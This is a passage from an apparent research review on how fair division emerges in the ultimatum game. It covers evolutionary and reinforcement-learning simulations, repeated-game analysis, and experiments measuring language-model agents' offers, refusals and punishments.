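In a smaller version of the game, the proposer can choose an even split, which gives both players 2, or a low offer, which gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1 if it is accepted. A refused offer earns the proposer nothing, so proposers will choose the even split if more than a third of responders would refuse the low offer. Random errors push responders towards an equal mix of accepting and refusing, which is more refusal than fairness requires. Responders earn less by refusing, which pushes them back towards accepting, but only weakly while low offers are rare. Gale and colleagues show that, for very small amounts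 of noise, the even split can last if responders are more than about 5.8 times as noisy as proposers. It could not last if a successful low offer earned the proposer 5, because even if half of responders refused, the low offer would earn 2.5 on average, which is more than the 2 from an even split.

Gale and colleagues warn readers not to take the figure of about 20 percent too seriously, because it depends on their assumptions about noise. But the outcome hardly changed when they assumed that confused agents choose an even split with a probability of up to 95 percent. Responders who insist on half earn too little when most offers are around nine slices, so they remain rare. Noise can keep offers between strangers well above the minimum, but in the full game it did not lead to even splits.

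Weak selection, in which earnings have little influence on which strategies spread, can have a similar effect. In *Emergent Dynamics of Fairness in the Spatial Coevolution of Proposer and Responder*, Suzuki, Okamoto and Arita (2015) modelled proposers and responders as two species on a grid. Weaker selection generally favoured fair strategies, and local interaction then made no significant difference compared with interaction across the whole grid. Local interaction helped fairness more when selection was strong. David Rand and three colleagues had connected noise with fairness in 2013.

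Individual learners can take a very long time to reach the minimum offer. *Learning in Extensive-Form Games* (Roth and Erev, 1995) uses a model in which an agent has a number for each possible choice and picks each choice with probability proportional to its number. After each round, the agent adds what it earned to the number for the choice it made. Suppose two agents are dividing 10. A responder who accepts an offer of 1 adds only 1 to the number for the strategy that led it to accept, so it is slow to learn to take small offers. A proposer adds nothing when a demand for 9 is refused, but adds 6 whenever a demand for 6 is accepted. Proposers therefore tend to give up extreme demands before responders learn to accept them.

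Roth and Erev ran 100 pairs of such learners from random starting points. In one version, agents permanently dropped any choice whose probability fell below 1 percent. After 100,000 rounds, the proposer's most common demand was 9 in only five pairs, while it was 6 in 23 pairs and an even split in 18. In another version, agents kept experimenting and slowly forgot the past. After 100,000 rounds, the most common demand was 8 in 80 of the 100 pairs, and all five pairs that Roth and Erev followed for a million rounds reached 9. Proposers in that version did end up making low offers, but only after far more rounds than any person could play in a laboratory.

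The learners can reach a lopsided result, so slowness alone does not explain why they do not reach one in the ultimatum game. Roth and Erev gave the same rule to players of a *best-shot game*, in which two players contribute to a shared good in turn and only the larger contribution counts. The first player does best by contributing nothing and leaving the second to contribute. Within 300 rounds, half of the simulated first players contributed nothing with a probability above 90 percent. Gale and colleagues suggest why the two games differ. In a simplified best-shot game, the first player has a reason to contribute only if about 89 percent of second players would refuse to contribute themselves. In the simplified ultimatum game, rejections by just a third of responders are enough to make low offers unprofitable.

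People who met a new opponent in each of ten rounds also stayed far from the minimum. In the experiments that Roth and Erev set out to explain, the most common first-round demand was 500 of 1,000 tokens in the United States, Slovenia, Japan and Israel. By the tenth round it was still 500 in the United States and Slovenia, but it had risen to 600 in Israel, and demands in Japan clustered at 550 and 600. Slow learning could account for this pattern, but it does not explain why people started at half. Gale and colleagues think people bring habits into the laboratory from everyday bargaining, where they often meet the same people again.

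Roth and Erev's simulated players, unlike the human players, kept the same partner throughout. They could not benefit from this, because their learning rule has no memory of the previous round and no way to value a future one. A lasting partner can make refusal profitable only for an agent that can connect refusing an offer now with getting a better one later.

### When a refusal pays for itself

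If roles are fixed, the relationship is certain to continue, and refusing once would permanently raise a responder's share from $20 a day to $50, refusing is at least as good as accepting when the responder's discount factor γ is at least 0.4. For any low share l and better share m, the condition is γ ≥ l/m. If the low offer is 0.3 of the sum and the better offer is 0.5, the threshold is 0.6. If the low offer is 0.45, the threshold rises to 0.9, because refusing gives up more and gains less. This condition is calculated from the payoffs, not taken from any of the studies here. If the pair stays together each round only with probability p, pγ replaces γ.

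Few proposers will give in after one refusal. If it takes k refusals in a row, the condition becomes γᵏ ≥ l/m, so a responder can hold out much longer against a very low offer than against a slightly unfair one. With a discount factor of 0.9, a responder seeking an even split can refuse an offer of 0.1 up to 15 times without losing overall, but an offer of 0.3 only four times. Against an offer of 0.45, a single refusal just breaks even.

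The same arithmetic shows how quickly the incentive fades when a responder has many partners. Suppose the responder meets one of n proposers at random each day, and one refusal permanently changes the offers of the proposer who receives it. The refusal still costs l today, but now brings in an extra m − l on only one day in n. It pays if:

n ≤ γ(m − l) / [l(1 − γ)]

With γ at 0.9, l at 0.3 and m at 0.5, the limit is six proposers. In a market with seven or more, a purely self-interested responder should take the $30, because the benefit of teaching one proposer to offer more goes mostly to other people. For an offer of 0.1, the limit is 36.

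### Q-learners with a permanent partner

Zheng and colleagues provide the clearest simulation of two payoff-seeking learners who stay together. In their main runs, the proposer's offer and the responder's minimum can each be 0.3 (low), 0.5 (even) or 0.8 (overgenerous) of the sum, and the two agents choose simultaneously. Each agent treats the previous round's result, one of nine possible combinations, as its current situation.

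Each agent has two Q-tables, one for proposing and one for responding. Each table has nine rows for the situations and three columns for the choices, so it holds 27 estimates, which start as random numbers between 0 and 1. The agents choose at random 1 percent of the time. Zheng and colleagues analyse a typical run with a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9.

During roughly the first 60,000 rounds, the combinations that fail to produce a deal die out. Responders stop insisting on 0.8 because few offers satisfy them. As that demand disappears, proposers find that they have no need to offer 0.8 and can keep more by offering less. An offer of 0.3 to a responder who insists on 0.5 earns both agents nothing, so that combination disappears too. Three combinations remain:

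- an even offer to a responder who insists on half;
- a low offer to a responder who accepts it;
- an even offer to a responder who would have accepted less.

The last of these does not persist. The responder receives 0.5 whether or not it insists on half, so nothing it learns makes it more likely to insist. Eventually the proposer offers 0.3, the responder accepts, and the proposer keeps 0.7 from then on.

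A pair at the low split can still become fair. The responder may insist on half if it estimates that higher rewards could follow. If the proposer then raises its offer, both agents start earning 0.5 every round, and these steady rewards strengthen the even split. If the proposer does not raise its offer in time, the responder returns to accepting 0.3, and steady rewards strengthen the low split instead. A pair at the even split can also return to the low one. A responder that lowers its minimum by chance loses nothing at first, but the proposer may learn that low offers now succeed.

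Zheng and colleagues call this a branching process, because a pair goes one way or the other early and then almost never switches. Their equations help to show why. Once low offers have succeeded for a long time, the proposer values them at 0.7/(1 − 0.9), or 7, against 5 for an even split. Each refusal moves the estimate of 7 only a tenth of the way towards 4.5, the value of earning nothing now and splitting evenly afterwards. The low offer would fall below the even split only after sixteen refusals in the same situation, with no success in between. A responder with a discount factor of 0.9 gains from refusing only if the proposer switches to an even split after four refusals or fewer. Pairs therefore have to become fair before the proposer's estimates have settled.

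The outcome depends on both the learning rate and the discount factor. When both are 0.1, only the low split survives, because the responder gives almost no weight to the better offers that a refusal might bring. When both are 0.9, the agents value the future but keep overwriting what they have learned. A proposer facing a responder who accepts low offers still moves to an even offer nearly half the time, and fairness becomes unstable. With a high learning rate and a low discount factor, responders accept anything and proposers choose more or less at random.

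Zheng and colleagues also varied the low offer while holding the discount factor at 0.9. The table compares their results with the arithmetic above.

| Low offer | Discount factor needed for one refusal to pay | Refusals a responder can afford at 0.9 | Fair choices in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.2 | 15 | Nearly all |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 6 | About 80% |
| 0.30 | 0.6 | 4 | About 85% |
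| 0.45 | 0.9 | 1 | About half |

The figures for 0.25 and 0.30 are approximate, so their order means little. The overall decline is clear and fits the idea that responders find it harder to hold out against a better offer. The even mix at 0.45 also appears where, by the calculation, refusing just breaks even. Zheng and colleagues found a second such mix with a low offer of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.6, which is again exactly l/m. These two matches suggest that the responder's simple trade-off explains much of the result, though they are too few to establish a law, especially as the second run used more random exploration. Zheng and colleagues also derive a boundary from the proposer's side and report that the same method fails for the responder.

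The calculation assumes fixed roles, but the agents in the main runs take turns, which complicates the comparison. If two agents offer each other 0.3 on alternate days, each receives 0.7 one day and 0.3 the next, for an average of 0.5. Over time, that arrangement is as equal as splitting every sum in half. An agent that counted its earnings in both roles would therefore gain little or nothing by moving the pair to even splits.

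Fairness emerges anyway, probably because the agents do not combine the two roles. In Zheng and colleagues' equations, the proposer values a low offer as if it would propose, and keep 0.7, in every future round. If the responder's table works the same way, an agent learns each role as though it were permanent. That would explain why Zheng and colleagues got much the same results with alternating, random and fixed roles. The fixed-role runs are better evidence for the view that a lasting partner makes fairness pay, because in those runs the low split leaves one agent permanently worse off.

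### Are patience and memory enough?

Zheng and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion from these simulations that the wish to maximise accumulated rewards is sufficient to produce fairness and that "exogenous factors are not needed". They repeat the claim in their 2026 review. By exogenous factors they mean reputation, empathy, spite, the arrangement of a population and similar additions, which researchers used in earlier models to explain fair division and which are absent from the two-agent model.

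It does have a permanent partner, however, and each agent knows what the other did in the previous round. The programmer sets both conditions, and an agent cannot create them by being patient. They are as much a part of the interaction structure as reputation is.

Agents in the population version also have lasting partners. Zheng and colleagues arranged 50 agents in a line, where each played with its two nearest neighbours, and more than 80 percent of choices were fair in the end. Each agent kept separate Q-tables for each neighbour, so what it learned from one had no direct effect on how it treated the other. The population was therefore a row of lasting two-agent relationships. The review also describes a study of learners on a two-dimensional grid, where agents again have lasting neighbours. These learners raise, lower or keep their offers and minimums, and patience and a long memory again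 go with fairness.

A simulation could test this view by rematching the agents at random and changing nothing else, but Zheng and colleagues do not report any such runs. With random rematching, accepting 0.3 would be better than refusing it at any discount factor, apart from the small chance, in a small population, of meeting the same proposer again. The view therefore predicts that fairness would collapse. Offers might not fall all the way to the minimum, however, since Gale and colleagues show that learners who meet at random can stay well above it.

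*Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* includes a test of what the agents know. In some runs, the proposer remembers only its own last offer, while the responder still remembers both agents' choices. The partners stay together, and the learning rate and discount factor remain 0.1 and 0.9. When both agents seek only payoff, fairness disappears completely and the pair settles on the low split. In the runs where both agents remember both choices, about 85 percent of choices are fair. This is strong evidence against the claim that patience and experience are enough for fairness, because only the proposer's memory differs between the two sets of runs.

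The agents in the original simulations have information that proposers in an ordinary ultimatum game lack, which raises a question about realism. When an offer of half is accepted, an ordinary proposer does not find out whether the responder would have taken less, but these agents do. A natural middle case would let the proposer remember its last offer and whether the responder accepted it, as a human proposer would. Until someone runs that version, it is hard to say how much fairness a permanent partner would produce under ordinary conditions. In their review, Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not yet settled how to represent what a learner knows, and that few experiments with people have tested the basic principles of these models. They add that other learning rules might reproduce the same behaviour.

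Some evidence from people points in the expected direction. The review cites experiments with the trust game, in which one player hands over money, the amount grows, and the other player decides how much to return. Experienced players trusted each other much less when they knew which round would be the last than when the game had no fixed end. Trusting a partner differs from dividing a sum evenly, but both can depend on whether players expect another round.

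### Why longer relationships are not always fairer

Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty (2026), in *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game*, found that longer relationships are less fair in some conditions, even if the future makes refusing worthwhile. In their game, the proposer offers either an even split or a low share, and the responder simultaneously demands one or the other. After each round, the pair plays again with a fixed continuation probability, p, which the paper calls a discount factor.

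Agents in the model use *reactive strategies*, which depend only on the partner's last move. A fair agent always offers or demands half, and an unfair one always chooses the low amount. A complier starts with half and then copies its partner, so a proposer offers what the responder last demanded, and a responder demands what the proposer last offered. An anti-complier does the reverse.

Suppose the sum is $100, the low offer is $5, and everyone on both sides is a complier, so every pair splits evenly in every round. A greedy proposer then enters and always offers $5. In the first round, the responder demands $50, so there is no deal and the greedy proposer earns nothing. From the second round on, the responder copies the last offer and settles for $5, so the greedy proposer keeps $95 each round. Averaged over the expected length of the relationship, the greedy proposer earns $95p per round,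 while a fair proposer earns $50. The greedy proposer does better when p is above 50/95, or about 0.53, which corresponds to an expected relationship of just over two rounds.

In general, Mandal and colleagues find a critical value of (1 − h)/(1 − l), where h is the even share and l is the low one. Above it, a greedy proposer gains more from many rounds of exploiting a partner who gives in than it loses from the first refusal, while below it there is not enough time to recover that loss. A greedy proposer never gets a deal with a firm responder, who always demands half. A population of complying proposers and firm responders can therefore keep out agents who are always unfair, however long the relationships last.

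Even that combination has a weakness. As long as proposers are fair, a complying responder earns exactly as much as a firm one, so compliers can spread by chance, and greedy proposers can then exploit them. Mandal and colleagues accordingly find that unfair proposers and complying responders can invade the firm population together. Much the same thing happens in the two other models, where an effective threat to refuse is rarely tested and so is easily lost. The responders of Gale and colleagues lose little by staying ready to refuse, which they seldom do, and those of Zheng and colleagues lose nothing at first when they give up that readiness.

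Mandal and colleagues started with 50 unfair proposers and 50 unfair responders and introduced occasional mutants. The low offer was 5 percent, and selection was strong, so earnings greatly affected which strategies spread. After 100,000 generations, even splits were more common with a continuation probability of 0.3 than with 0.9. In the shorter relationships, the most common fair combinations were complying proposers paired with either complying or firm responders. In the longer ones, pairs of compliers almost disappeared and unfair combinations became more frequent. When selection was weak, the length of the relationship made little difference.

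These results seem to contradict those of Zheng and colleagues, who found more fairness when simulated agents gave more weight to the future. However, the models differ in important ways. A Q-learner can discover that staying firm brings higher rewards, while a complier's strategy requires it to give in after one refusal. Zheng and colleagues also change the agents' patience, whereas Mandal and colleagues change how long pairs can expect to stay together. In both models, a valuable future gives the responder a reason to hold out for a better offer and the proposer a reason to wait for the responder to give in. A longer relationship therefore favours fairness only if responders are at least as stubborn as proposers.

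The model has important limits, most of which Mandal and colleagues acknowledge. A real responder normally sees the offer before answering it, and people can remember more than one round. Populations in the model also change through selection among fixed strategies, not through individual learning. The exact critical value is unlikely to apply outside the model, but the reasoning behind it probably does, because a responder who always gives in after one protest teaches its partner to ignore protests.

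### Repetition permits many divisions

The *folk theorem*, so called because game theorists knew it before anyone published it, is a general result about repeated games. If players are patient enough and the game has no known last round, any outcome that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself alone can last as an equilibrium, in which neither player could gain by changing only its own strategy. In the ultimatum game, neither player can guarantee itself anything, because the responder can refuse every offer and the proposer can offer nothing. Almost any division can therefore last as an equilibrium when the game is repeated under these conditions.

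Suppose two purchasing agents with fixed roles settle on an offer of x dollars out of $100. If the proposer ever offers less, the responder refuses, and they return to x the next day. If the responder ever accepts less, the proposer offers only $1 from then on, and the responder takes it. The greatest temptation for the responder is an offer of x − 1. Accepting it brings x − 1 today and $1 a day afterwards, while refusing brings nothing today and x a day afterwards. Refusing is at least as good when:

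γx / (1 − γ) ≥ (x − 1) + γ / (1 − γ)

This simplifies to γ ≥ 0.5 for every x, so the same level of patience supports an offer of $10, $50 or $90.

Many divisions are equilibria even when the game is played once. In the 40-slice game of Gale and colleagues, any offer from 1 to 40 can be an equilibrium if responders would refuse anything lower. In a single meeting, though, a responder who carried out that threat would only hurt itself. Repetition can make the threat worth carrying out, for unequal divisions as well as equal ones. The folk theorem thus supports the claim that a lasting partner can make fairness advantageous, but it gives no reason to expect an even split.

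The simulations do not supply that reason either, because they give the agents so few choices. Mandal and colleagues allow only a low offer and an even one, so any responder who gets more than the low offer gets exactly half. Zheng and colleagues add an overgenerous offer and acknowledge that a fuller version would allow a continuous range. Their results suggest that such a range would matter. When the low offer was 0.45, agents settled on it about as often as on 0.5. Agents drawn to equality for its own sake would have clearly preferred 0.5.

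By the earlier arithmetic, a responder who receives 0.5 and could get an overgenerous 0.8 in every later round by refusing once should refuse if its discount factor is above 0.625. The agents have a discount factor of 0.9, yet they hardly ever demand 0.8. The demand disappears in the early rounds because no proposer has learned to offer that much, so responders who demand it seldom get a deal. Early learning, and not patience alone, therefore keeps the agents from settling on a division that favours the responder.

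Mandal and colleagues describe an experiment in which the same two people played the ultimatum game repeatedly and could offer any amount. Some responders refused many fair offers to build a reputation for toughness. Repetition made refusal useful to them, as the second view predicts, but they used it to pursue more than half.

Repetition allows so many outcomes that it cannot explain fair division by itself. Agents might settle on the even split because they can choose only a few amounts, because early learning eliminates the alternatives, or because they already have some preference for equality.

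### Fairness as part of the reward

A designer can supply that preference directly. In *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, each agent has one Q-table for its own payoff and another for fairness. The fairness table receives a bonus r whenever both agents earn the same amount and nothing otherwise. The agent combines the two tables when it chooses:

combined value = (1 − ω) × payoff value + ω × fairness value

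The weight ω runs from 0, where only payoff counts, to 1, where only equality counts. In the symmetric version, both agents have the same weight, keep fixed roles and remember both choices from the previous round. Payoff-only agents make even offers about 85 percent of the time, and that figure rises to nearly 100 percent as the weight or the bonus grows.

With a bonus of 0.2 and a weight of 0.2, responders mostly insist on half. At a weight of 0.5, they more often set their minimum at 0.3, although proposers still offer them half. At 0.8, most responders insist on half again. The study describes those in the middle range as forgiving, because they would accept an occasional low offer to save the deal. When only equality counts, responders set a minimum of 0.8 about as often as 0.3 or half, because a refusal leaves both agents with nothing, which is also an equal outcome.

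In the middle range, a count of even splits can mislead. Nearly every offer is even, but most responders would accept a low one. The proposers offer half because their own reward includes a bonus for equality, so the threat of refusal does little to maintain the pattern. Under the maintenance test, this is weak evidence of a norm, even though these agents divide the money more evenly than the payoff-only learners do.

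In a second version of the model, only the responder still receives the fairness bonus. The proposer is rewarded only for its payoff and remembers only its own last offer. If the bonus and its weight are small, both agents settle on the low split. As the bonus and its weight increase, responders begin to insist on half and proposers learn to offer it. Enforcement matters in this case because the proposer's only reason to share is the risk of refusal. But the responder refuses low offers because the programmer rewarded it for equality.

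## The view that language-model agents inherit fairness from people

A designer who builds an agent on a language model may not need to write an equality bonus, because the model was trained on text about how people share and punish, and its developers also trained it to give acceptable answers. On the third view, such a purchasing agent may offer $50 out of $100, or refuse an offer of $10, even in a one-shot exchange with no history of trade.

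Human raters may strengthen this tendency. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes two experiments in which 2,658 people judged how language models should act on someone else's behalf in the dictator and ultimatum games. They disapproved of relatively low offers from a model and expected more equal ones. If the people who rate a model's answers during post-training feel the same way, training will reward even splits.

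### Stakes from the prompt and stakes from training

Anagnou and Salge distinguish two ways something can come to matter to a language-model agent. A *prompt-loaded stake* comes from text in the prompt, such as an instruction to earn as many points as possible, and lasts only as long as that text is there. An *emulated stake* comes from training and persists from one prompt to the next. The model acts as though fairness or approval mattered to it, without having the needs and fears that make them matter to people. An instruction such as "get a good deal" falls between the two, because it leaves the model to decide what counts as good.

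Most ultimatum experiments with language models combine two kinds of stake. The prompt supplies the points, while any reluctance to accept an unequal split comes from training. Anagnou and Salge suggest running the same situation twice, once with explicit payoffs and once with only a loose instruction, to show which tendencies the model already has.

Their main example is conformity. A model that answers a question correctly on its own will often change its answer when the prompt lists several other participants who all gave the same wrong answer. Nothing in the prompt rewards agreement, so the tendency must come from training. In a related experiment on questions with no correct answer, five of six models conformed more under social pressure, for example when ballots carried names or when the others were colleagues they would keep working with.

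This behaviour is still not a norm among agents. The other participants are lines of text that cannot react to the model's answer, and neither can the imaginary recipient of a fair offer in a single prompt. People once maintained the pattern by rewarding and punishing one another, but the agents that now display it have never done so. Anagnou and Salge call this an *emulated regularity*. They compare the model to a child who copies a custom that nobody enforces any more. Unlike the model, the child belongs to the community that once enforced the custom and could enforce it again.

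Post-training is arguably a form of enforcement, since people reward some answers and not others. Anagnou and Salge accept this but point out that the rewards stop once the model is in use. A norm could still form if the same models met and could refuse or fine one another. Experiments with single prompts therefore measure a tendency that might develop into a norm.

### One-shot offers, refusals and fines

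In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) ran single-round games with models from four developers, with 100 trials of each game with each model. They compared ordinary models with *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. The table gives results for three of the developers, with the reasoning model second in each pair.

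| Model | Average share given as dictator | Average lowest share accepted as responder | Trials in which it fined as third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 10% | 98 of 100 |
| o1 | 42% | 7% | 59 of 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 9% | 100 of 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 30% | 8% | 81 of 100 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 10% | 95 of 100 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28% | 22% | 100 of 100 |

The dictator-game results fit the third view well. GPT-4o gave exactly half in 99 of 100 trials, although nothing in the game rewarded sharing. People give about 28 percent on average, according to a meta-analysis cited in *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025).

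As responders, however, most of these models would accept about a tenth of the sum. The villagers of Yasawa likewise offered nearly half and accepted almost anything. The models were much more willing to fine a player who had treated someone else badly. A model loses points whether it refuses an offer or fines a player, so the payoffs do not explain the difference. Post-training might explain it, because developers train assistants to be accommodating about their own treatment and to object when others are wronged. Whatever the cause, an agent that shares generously may still do little to defend its owner against a greedy proposer.

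Reasoning reduced giving in all four model families, and o1 gave nothing in 16 percent of trials. Its effect on punishment was less consistent. OpenAI's and Google's reasoning models punished less than their ordinary models, while DeepSeek's and Anthropic's punished less in one game and more in two. Inherited generosity seems to weaken when a model works through the payoffs, at least in these models, which are now several generations old.

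*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) examined how the cost of punishing affects models' decisions. It compared 1,017 people with 4,068 simulated observers, each with its own persona, running on GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 or DeepSeek-R1. The observer held 10 points and saw one player divide 30 points with another. The observer could then pay a set price of 0 to 9 points to reduce the divider's earnings to zero.

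People fined more often as the division became less equal and less often as the price of fining rose. The models fined much more often as soon as the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14, then stayed at about the same high rate up to 20–10. The odds of a fine were about 12 times higher for o3-mini than for people, and about 45 times higher for DeepSeek-R1. In a statistical model that Liu and colleagues fitted to predict each decision, the price accounted for 31 percent of the factors' total weight for people and 11 to 28 percent for the language models. The reasoning models responded to the price more like people did, while GPT-3.5 fined more often as the price rose.

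A model has nothing to spend its points on, so they may matter only because the prompt mentions them, while the aversion to unequal splits comes from training. That would explain the low weight on cost. The result may therefore overstate how readily an agent would punish with its owner's money, unless the agent gives that money as little weight as points. A hospital would not want its agent to pay $9 to punish a supplier's agent for keeping $16 out of $30.

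The models' severity also came partly from a question in the main experiment, in which observers were asked to rate their feelings after seeing the division. When Liu and colleagues left out that question, fines became less frequent, and the drop was larger for three of the four models than for people.

The ultimatum game shows a similar link with emotion. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer ACCEPT or REJECT to every whole-dollar offer below half, for sums from $5 to $15. They induced sadness or disgust either through the prompt or by altering the model's internal activations. Most models then rejected more offers, as sad or disgusted people do. Tak and colleagues report these shifts relative to a neutral condition, so their results don't show how often a model rejects offers without induced emotion.

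Another of their experiments is closer to a purchasing agent's work. People usually ask more for an object they own than they would pay to buy it. Qwen3-4B, a small model, did the reverse. Across items such as mugs and notebooks, it would sell for an average of $5.17 and buy for an average of $7.89. Tak and colleagues suggest that post-training for helpfulness may lead models to set fair prices when they should be pursuing their own interests. An agent that priced this way would tend to overpay as a buyer and undercharge as a seller.

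### Human text or post-training

If both human text and post-training can make a model fair, the cleanest way to separate their effects is to compare a *base model*, which has only learned to predict text, with its post-trained version. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, using records of psychological experiments covering 208,021 people and almost 26 million responses. They gave each model the record of a session and measured the probability it assigned to what the person did.

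Post-trained models predicted people less well in almost every comparison. The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. In the Qwen family, however, it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Post-training does not always have this effect, since a model trained further on human experimental data predicted people better even in new tasks.

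Seven of the newly added data sets come from economic games, including one from a study of punishment in public goods games. Binz and colleagues found the decline in every domain, with the largest declines in language and reasoning tasks, but they do not report separate results for fair division or punishment. Worse prediction also does not show whether a model has become more or less fair than people. A model that always predicted an even split would be bad at predicting people's choices in the dictator game, as would one that always predicted that the dictator keeps the whole sum.

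Bargaining provides a closer test. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well 120 pairs of base and post-trained models predicted 10,050 human decisions. In the bargaining game, two players took turns proposing how to divide a sum that shrank each round, and the models predicted whether a person would accept the latest proposal. Base models did better in 75 of the 79 valid comparisons, but their advantage disappeared in first rounds, before the players had any history. Post-trained models did better, by about four to one, at predicting one-shot games with two choices per player.

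Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training shifts a model's predictions from what people do towards what people ought to do. On that reading, a base model has learned retaliation and grudges along with fairness, and post-training makes it predict less retaliation. But "ought" can mean either what game theory prescribes or what a considerate person would do. In the one-shot games, post-trained models' predictions were closer to the game-theoretic solution, which in the ultimatum game is a tiny offer that the responder accepts, whereas a considerate person would suggest half. The result therefore does not show whether post-training raises or lowers offers.

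Predicting that someone will refuse an offer is also different from refusing one. To separate the effects of pretraining and post-training, researchers would need to have base and post-trained versions of the same model play the ultimatum and third-party punishment games themselves. The result is hard to guess, because in the conformity research post-training reduced conformity sharply in two model families but only slightly in two others, whose base models conformed little to begin with.

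Differences between developers offer indirect evidence. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, most of them repeated for ten rounds. Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50 percent in the ultimatum game, while OpenAI's newest models offered less. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. It fell from 50.3 to 1.5 percent across generations of OpenAI's small models and rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent across Google's.

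Behaviour therefore depends on the model as well as the game, as the third view predicts. Affonso attributes the differences mainly to post-training, because the models performed similarly in games of coordination and competition, where they could draw on shared text. This explanation is plausible, but the models also differ in size and other respects, so comparing models from different companies cannot isolate the effect of one stage of training.

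### Recognising a famous game

The ultimatum game appears in many textbooks and papers, so a model may reproduce the published result. Tak and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. The effects of sadness and disgust on refusals are well documented, and a model could have learned about them without acquiring any general tendency to resist unfairness.

Changing the names may not stop models from recognizing a game. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) describes several disguised versions of tic-tac-toe with the same underlying moves. Models often identified the game when only the symbols or the basic presentation had changed, and much less often under heavier disguises. They played about equally well either way, so their play does not seem to have depended on recognizing the game. This may not be true of choosing a fair offer, which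 has no solution that a model can work out as it can the best move in tic-tac-toe.

Changing the payoffs so that the familiar answer becomes wrong is more informative. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) includes a version of the ultimatum game that gives the responder 40 points for rejecting. A responder who follows the payoffs should now reject an offer of 37, which people would usually accept in the ordinary game. The design includes fixed offers from 10 to 50 points because a model that plays both roles may never make itself an offer low enough to test this. The one-shot experiments described above lack such a check, so they cannot rule out recall of familiar answers.

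Recognizing a game could also make models less fair, because textbooks teach the selfish solution as well as reporting what people do. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) reports that adding explicit payoffs to realistic scenarios made models' play more self-interested. In 490 prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs and no story, the vast majority of models defected. Results from bare laboratory games may therefore underestimate how fairly the same model would act in a practical task such as ordering gloves.

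### Wording, stakes and language

If a model has inherited a stable sense of fairness, irrelevant details should not change its behaviour much. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* with a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, which measures cooperation rather than fair division. They multiplied every penalty in the game by the same number, which ranged from 0.01 to 1,000. This leaves the incentives unchanged, much like stating a price in cents instead of dollars.

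Cooperation changed substantially with the stakes in the five models tested, often in opposite directions. When no penalty was larger than 1, all five cooperated more after the instruction "You are selfish" than after "You are cooperative". Claude and Gemini showed the opposite pattern at larger scales. People's offers in the ultimatum game also respond to stakes, but only slightly.

The language of the prompt also matters. *The Language of Bargaining* (2026) compares ultimatum games in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati. With one version of the prompt, responders' earnings in Gujarati differed significantly from those in English and Hindi, but proposers' earnings did not differ significantly between any languages. Such differences might reflect the customs of the people who write in each language, but they can also come from translation. For example, in the experiment by Han and colleagues,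 the Arabic and Chinese prompts described the outcomes as penalties and then told the agent to maximise its reward.

These results count against the claim that a model applies the same fairness norm across situations. An agent that offers half in one prompt may offer something else if someone translates the prompt or changes the units. The results do not refute the weaker claim that agents inherit fairness from people, since people's behaviour also depends on how a situation is described.

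### The lives behind the text

The people who wrote the training text bought from shopkeepers, worked with the same colleagues for years and worried about their reputations. If markets or lasting relationships taught them to be fair, a model's fairness comes indirectly from those structures. The third view would then explain how the agent became fair, but not why people were fair in the first place.

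Anagnou and Salge agree that models would respond differently if people had lived differently. They add that human tendencies probably developed where they were useful, while a model inherits them whether or not they are useful in its own circumstances. A model may therefore share generously in a market where generosity only loses money. The third view can still be right about how such an agent will behave, but the agent's fair offers are weak evidence that fairness can arise without a supporting structure, because human societies may already have supplied that structure.

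Researchers could examine this by varying the culture a model draws on. *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (2025) uses a prompt that describes a tribe and tells the model to answer as a representative member, dividing a sum equal to a day's work. If a model offered about a quarter as a Machiguenga villager and half as a Lamalera whaler, that would suggest that it had learned several norms and that the prompt selected among them. However, the model might also have learned these figures from published tables of results. A described background is also not a reliable substitute for a real one. Binz and colleagues found that adding a participant's age, nationality and other details hardly improved predictions of what that person would do. Training separate models on text from different societies would be a better but much more expensive test.

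The writers' lives can't explain everything, however. Cooperation collapsed within a few generations of OpenAI's small models, while it rose in Google's. Human writing did not change that much or in opposite directions. Decisions within the companies probably caused much of the difference, so a later version of the same purchasing agent may divide the saving on gloves differently.

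## What reputation, choice of partner and competition do to fair division

A responder with one lasting partner can gain by refusing a low offer, but the gain shrinks as the number of partners grows. Refusing could still be worthwhile in a market where proposers can find out how a responder has dealt with others, where traders are free to walk away, or where several traders compete for the same deal. *Models of the evolution of fairness in the ultimatum game* reviews 36 theoretical models from three decades, sorts them into six families and finds no consensus on which mechanism explains fairness.

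### A reputation for refusing

Suppose the purchasing agents meet a new partner every day, but some proposers can look up the lowest offers a responder has accepted. If an agent accepts $10 today, proposers who find out may offer it only $10 later. Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000) modelled this situation in *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*, where no two players need to meet twice.

The first model is a game with only two possible offers, both less than half of the total. Greedy players offer the low amount and accept it. Fair players offer the high amount and refuse the low one. Soft players offer the high amount but would accept the low one. Everyone proposes and responds equally often, and strategies that earn more become more common.

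Without information, soft players earn exactly as much as fair ones while everyone offers the high amount, so soft players can become common by chance. Greedy players then exploit them and take over. The models of lasting partners had the same weakness.

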